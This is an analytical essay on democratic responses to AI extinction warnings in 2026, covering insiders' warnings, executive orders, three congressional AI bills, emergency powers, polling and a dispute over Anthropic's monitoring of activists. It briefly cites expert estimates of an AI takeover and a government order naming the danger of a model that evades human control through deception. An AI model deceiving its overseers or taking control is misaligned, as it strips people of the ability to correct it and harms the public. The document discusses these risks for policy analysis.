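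An attack on a company executive does less direct damage to elections or rights, so the harm to democracy depends more on how the state responds. The Polarization Research Lab warns that fear of violence has made authoritarian solutions more appealing to Americans. Veilleux-Lepage argues that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably speed up the violence, because many of the grievances are legitimate and people would see themselves losing another way to raise them. A government could then cite the new attacks as proof that its crackdown was right.

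American governments have responded this way to a similar movement. In 2005 an FBI official called animal rights extremism and eco-terrorism the country's leading domestic terrorism threat, although the activists, who had committed many arsons, had killed nobody in the United States. The next year Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, with no expiration date. Prosecutors used it in 2009 to charge four people over protests outside researchers' homes, but a judge dismissed the case in 2010 because the indictment didn't explain what crime they had allegedly committed.

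Japan was more restrained after a far worse attack. In 1997 an independent commission refused to dissolve Aum Shinrikyo under the country's anti-subversion law, because it no longer considered the sect dangerous enough. Parliament passed a narrower law in 1999 that let officials monitor groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder, so it did not apply to groups that only preached that the world was ending. The commission must renew the monitoring at least every three years, and officials were still monitoring Aum's main successor more than 25 years after the law passed.

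## AI extinction warnings in democratic politics

Very few people who expect AI to end humanity turn to violence. Many more try to persuade governments, and in the autumn of 2026 some of these people were building AI themselves. Elected officials had to decide whether to believe them and, if so, how much power to take.

### The warnings

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems research and build their own successors.

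The public alarm began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay within days calling on companies and countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Amodei also wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

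In 2020 Toby Ord also gave AI a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but over a century. Hubinger's estimate covers a shorter period, so it implies a higher average risk per year. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

In November Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, had led AI safety at a US government institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board. He opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that even the president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die,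 but he did not predict extinction. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than expected (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures imply about a 30% chance that humans would lose control if one appeared that soon. Nobody can check these numbers against past cases, and other experts reject them.

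The warnings left legislators heavily dependent on a few specialists, which is how guardianship could begin. But most of these specialists did not ask to rule. Coxon gave up his job, Amodei asked for more outside observers, and Christiano wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

### How officials responded

Franzen writes that President Donald Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) dismissed the idea that AI was escaping human control. A week after Coxon resigned, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that legislators still had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes Republican senator Josh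 Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their joint AI bill. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

On 29 September, after meeting with technology executives, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

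In securitisation theory's terms, the insiders had announced a threat to survival, and Trump, the most powerful member of their audience, had rejected the claim. Yet his administration was already taking more control over the companies. In June he had signed an order asking them to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" that included Vance and the treasury secretary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) notes that its leader is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies.

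*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. Congress had not passed a law setting up this system, so the next president could drop it in a day, which makes it less likely than a statute to become permanent. But a company that needs officials' goodwill to release a product has good reason not to criticise them, and the public has no statutory standard for judging officials' decisions.

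### Three proposals before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to write the government's role into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the executive could do | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|---|
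| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Block dangerous models, but not set binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Set safety standards, halt or block models, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

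Of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act gives the executive the least power. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) published a version in July that defined a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, so a law that fear of extinction helped to pass could apply to events the size of an industrial accident. The July version also contained an emergency power and would have overridden some state laws. The revised bill, like the other two proposals, leaves stronger state laws in place, which provides a check on the president, who does not control the states.

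Under the FRONTIER Act a company could release a model unless the government stepped in, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would need permission first. Requiring permission is safer if a single bad release could be disastrous, but it would also let an official hurt a company just by delaying the decision. Both proposals rely on independent organisations to test models, so an official who blocked a model that had passed would at least have to explain why.

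The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the government could require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others, giving the courts a part in enforcement.

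The SAFE AI draft would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues think this delay is too long given the pace of AI. The delay could also be a problem for democracy, because an official whom the president can dismiss would have the most drastic power before most of the system around it existed. Congress could reduce that danger by making each order lapse after a few weeks unless the regulator published evidence for it.

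All three proposals are ordinary legislation, and none depends on a declared state of emergency. Legislators would debate them, companies could generally challenge the regulator's orders in court, and a later Congress could repeal the laws. But the PATRIOT Act was ordinary legislation too, and the parts without an expiry date have been the hardest to remove. For now, Congress is more likely to do too little than to panic. None of the proposals is law, only one has a Republican sponsor, and all will have to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January.

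### Emergency and national-security powers

No democracy appears to have declared a legal state of emergency over AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders declared a "national emergency" over it, but a senator can't activate emergency powers. He was asking Congress to vote to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In that respect, his declaration resembles the climate emergencies that councils have declared.

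President Joe Biden came closer in October 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report the training of very powerful models and the results of their safety tests. His order listed several dangers, including a model that might evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden had taken this power partly out of fear of AI, and it ended after about fifteen months without a struggle.

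The harshest use of national-security powers against an AI company arose from a dispute over military use, not extinction risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop those limits. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that the Pentagon had gone ahead. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to The Hill.

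Anthropic called the designation legally unsound and said Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing other business with the company. The American Civil Liberties Union told an appeals court in April that the government may not use such a label to punish a company for speaking about the dangers of AI surveillance, as MLex's *ACLU says Anthropic has right to put guardrails on AI* (2026) reports. The Pentagon also had a democratic argument, that an elected government rather than a supplier should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But a government that objects to a supplier's terms can buy from someone else.

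This dispute is the best evidence that officials might use AI safety powers against critics or rivals. If the government will call a company a security risk during an argument over a contract, it could also call the company's next model unsafe. A licensing law would give it another way to do so, though if the law included published standards, the company could cite them in court. Franzen agrees with Trump that fears of extinction are overblown, but thinks the greater danger is that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another, and says the administration has supplied the clearest evidence for this.

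European governments have mostly used ordinary law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, subject to review by the EU's courts. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator issued an urgent order against ChatGPT over personal data and the protection of children. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes, which shows that a narrow emergency order can be lifted quickly when the company knows what it has to fix.

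### What the public fears and wants

The September warnings seem to have frightened people quickly. In a Blue Rose Research survey of roughly 2,300 people, dated the day after Coxon resigned, 64% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger human survival one day, and 80% expected it to wipe out many jobs over the next decade or sooner. The journalist Joe Weisenthal said the results showed a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. Franzen cautions that Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats and that a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. Fear that rose so quickly may also fade quickly, as deference did in Britain between waves of Covid-19.

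People want the government to act, and they don't trust the industry. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Agreeing with "guardrails" requires no sacrifice, so the first figure is weak evidence of how much people would give up for safety. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll by their own publication, Transformer, found support for a more demanding position: voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. None of these questions was about whether people would accept rule by decree or a delayed election, so the polls show demand for regulation but not for emergency rule.

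Concern about AI does not follow party lines. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. In a Gallup survey the same year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules on safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Republicans and Democrats differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

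That agreement could protect democracy, because a president would find it harder to present AI's critics as the other party's cause. It could also remove the check that partisan opposition provides. After September 11 both parties voted for the PATRIOT Act, and few members of Congress had a political reason to read it sceptically.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Many critics worry that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or treating some groups unfairly. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat,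 described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. The experiments are large, and they are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more worry about one danger leaves less for another.

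But Hoes and Gilardi measured people's feelings just after they had read some headlines, and months of front-page warnings might have a different effect. Legislators' time is also limited. A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same day, but a committee that spends a month on one bill has less time for others. Congress has not obviously neglected present harms, since Newsweek lists pending bills on subjects from copyright to "kill switches" for AI. But none of them had passed the House by mid-September, so the bigger obstacle seemed to be passing any bill at all.

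### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He thinks companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build machines beyond ordinary understanding, which leads journalists to assume that the people who build AI must know best. Saying that a product might end the world also suggests that it is powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar complaint. In Peter Thiel's version of the argument, the warnings serve a future world state instead of the companies.

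The people who gave the warnings don't all fit Ball's account. Coxon left his job, and Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. If the warnings are marketing, they seem to work badly on the public, since few people trust the companies' leaders. Amodei wrote in August that he did not think warnings were the main reason for the public's negative view of AI, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". An executive can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from being seen to handle it responsibly, so a company's motives don't determine whether its warning is true.

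Some people also suspect that large companies want regulation because small rivals can't afford to comply. The July version of the FRONTIER Act placed extra duties, such as a yearly independent audit, on developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Rep. Obernolte's office published a statement saying this would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Such rules would mostly burden the companies whose leaders are giving the warnings. Requiring a licence for every advanced model might favour them more, because they have the lawyers and Washington contacts to get one.

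Refusing to regulate has a democratic cost too, because it leaves the decisions to unelected executives. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about a series of security incidents. He wrote again because the company's reply was, as he put it, "silent" on whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had safeguards against further incidents. If Anthropic is right about the danger, that decision affects everyone, but a member of Congress could do little about it beyond asking questions.

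### The dispute over monitoring activists

In September 2026 the journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development, and called its approach "pre-crime". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeated the claim in stronger terms. If the reports are accurate, Anthropic, which itself warns about extinction from AI, would be monitoring people who took that warning seriously.

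Boguslaw relied partly on an August job advertisement for an analyst who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats to Anthropic, including terrorism, crime and activism. A related advertisement on Anthropic's recruitment page, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, has nearly the same list. So Anthropic counts activism among the threats it tracks, but neither list specifically mentions critics of AI. The lead assesses risks to the whole organisation, and according to the advertisement, a separate team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff.

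The evidence about protests comes from a podcast in which two members of Anthropic's security staff spoke with the head of Samdesk, which alerts clients to developing incidents. One staff member said Samdesk had given about an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest forward, which let Anthropic take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. The other said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that none of this shows Anthropic can predict who will commit a crime, investigated individual protesters, or used Claude to watch them.

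Anthropic did not answer the *Prospect*'s request for comment. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. This confirms that it monitors some individuals, though "concerning" could cover anything from a death threat to an angry post. An AI company that monitored no one would look careless after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April.

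In the most troubling case, Anthropic reported a customer to San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic refused to give officers the messages, citing company policy, so they could not judge for themselves how serious he was. Police did not arrest him, and he later said he had been joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent may be liable if a crime follows. But he warned, Common Dreams reports, that growing public hostility pushes AI companies to report too many people, including some who should not interest the police.

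The public evidence therefore shows that a corporate security team treats protest as one of the risks it watches, but not that it runs a programme to surveil dissenters. Boguslaw worries more about what would happen if the government classed AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Companies would then get more intelligence from federal agencies and more influence over whom those agencies regard as a threat, and opponents of AI might be labelled extremists. Anthropic already forbids its customers to use its products for predictive policing, but a company can rewrite its own policy. A law could bind AI companies by specifying when they may report a user to the police and what evidence they must hand over.
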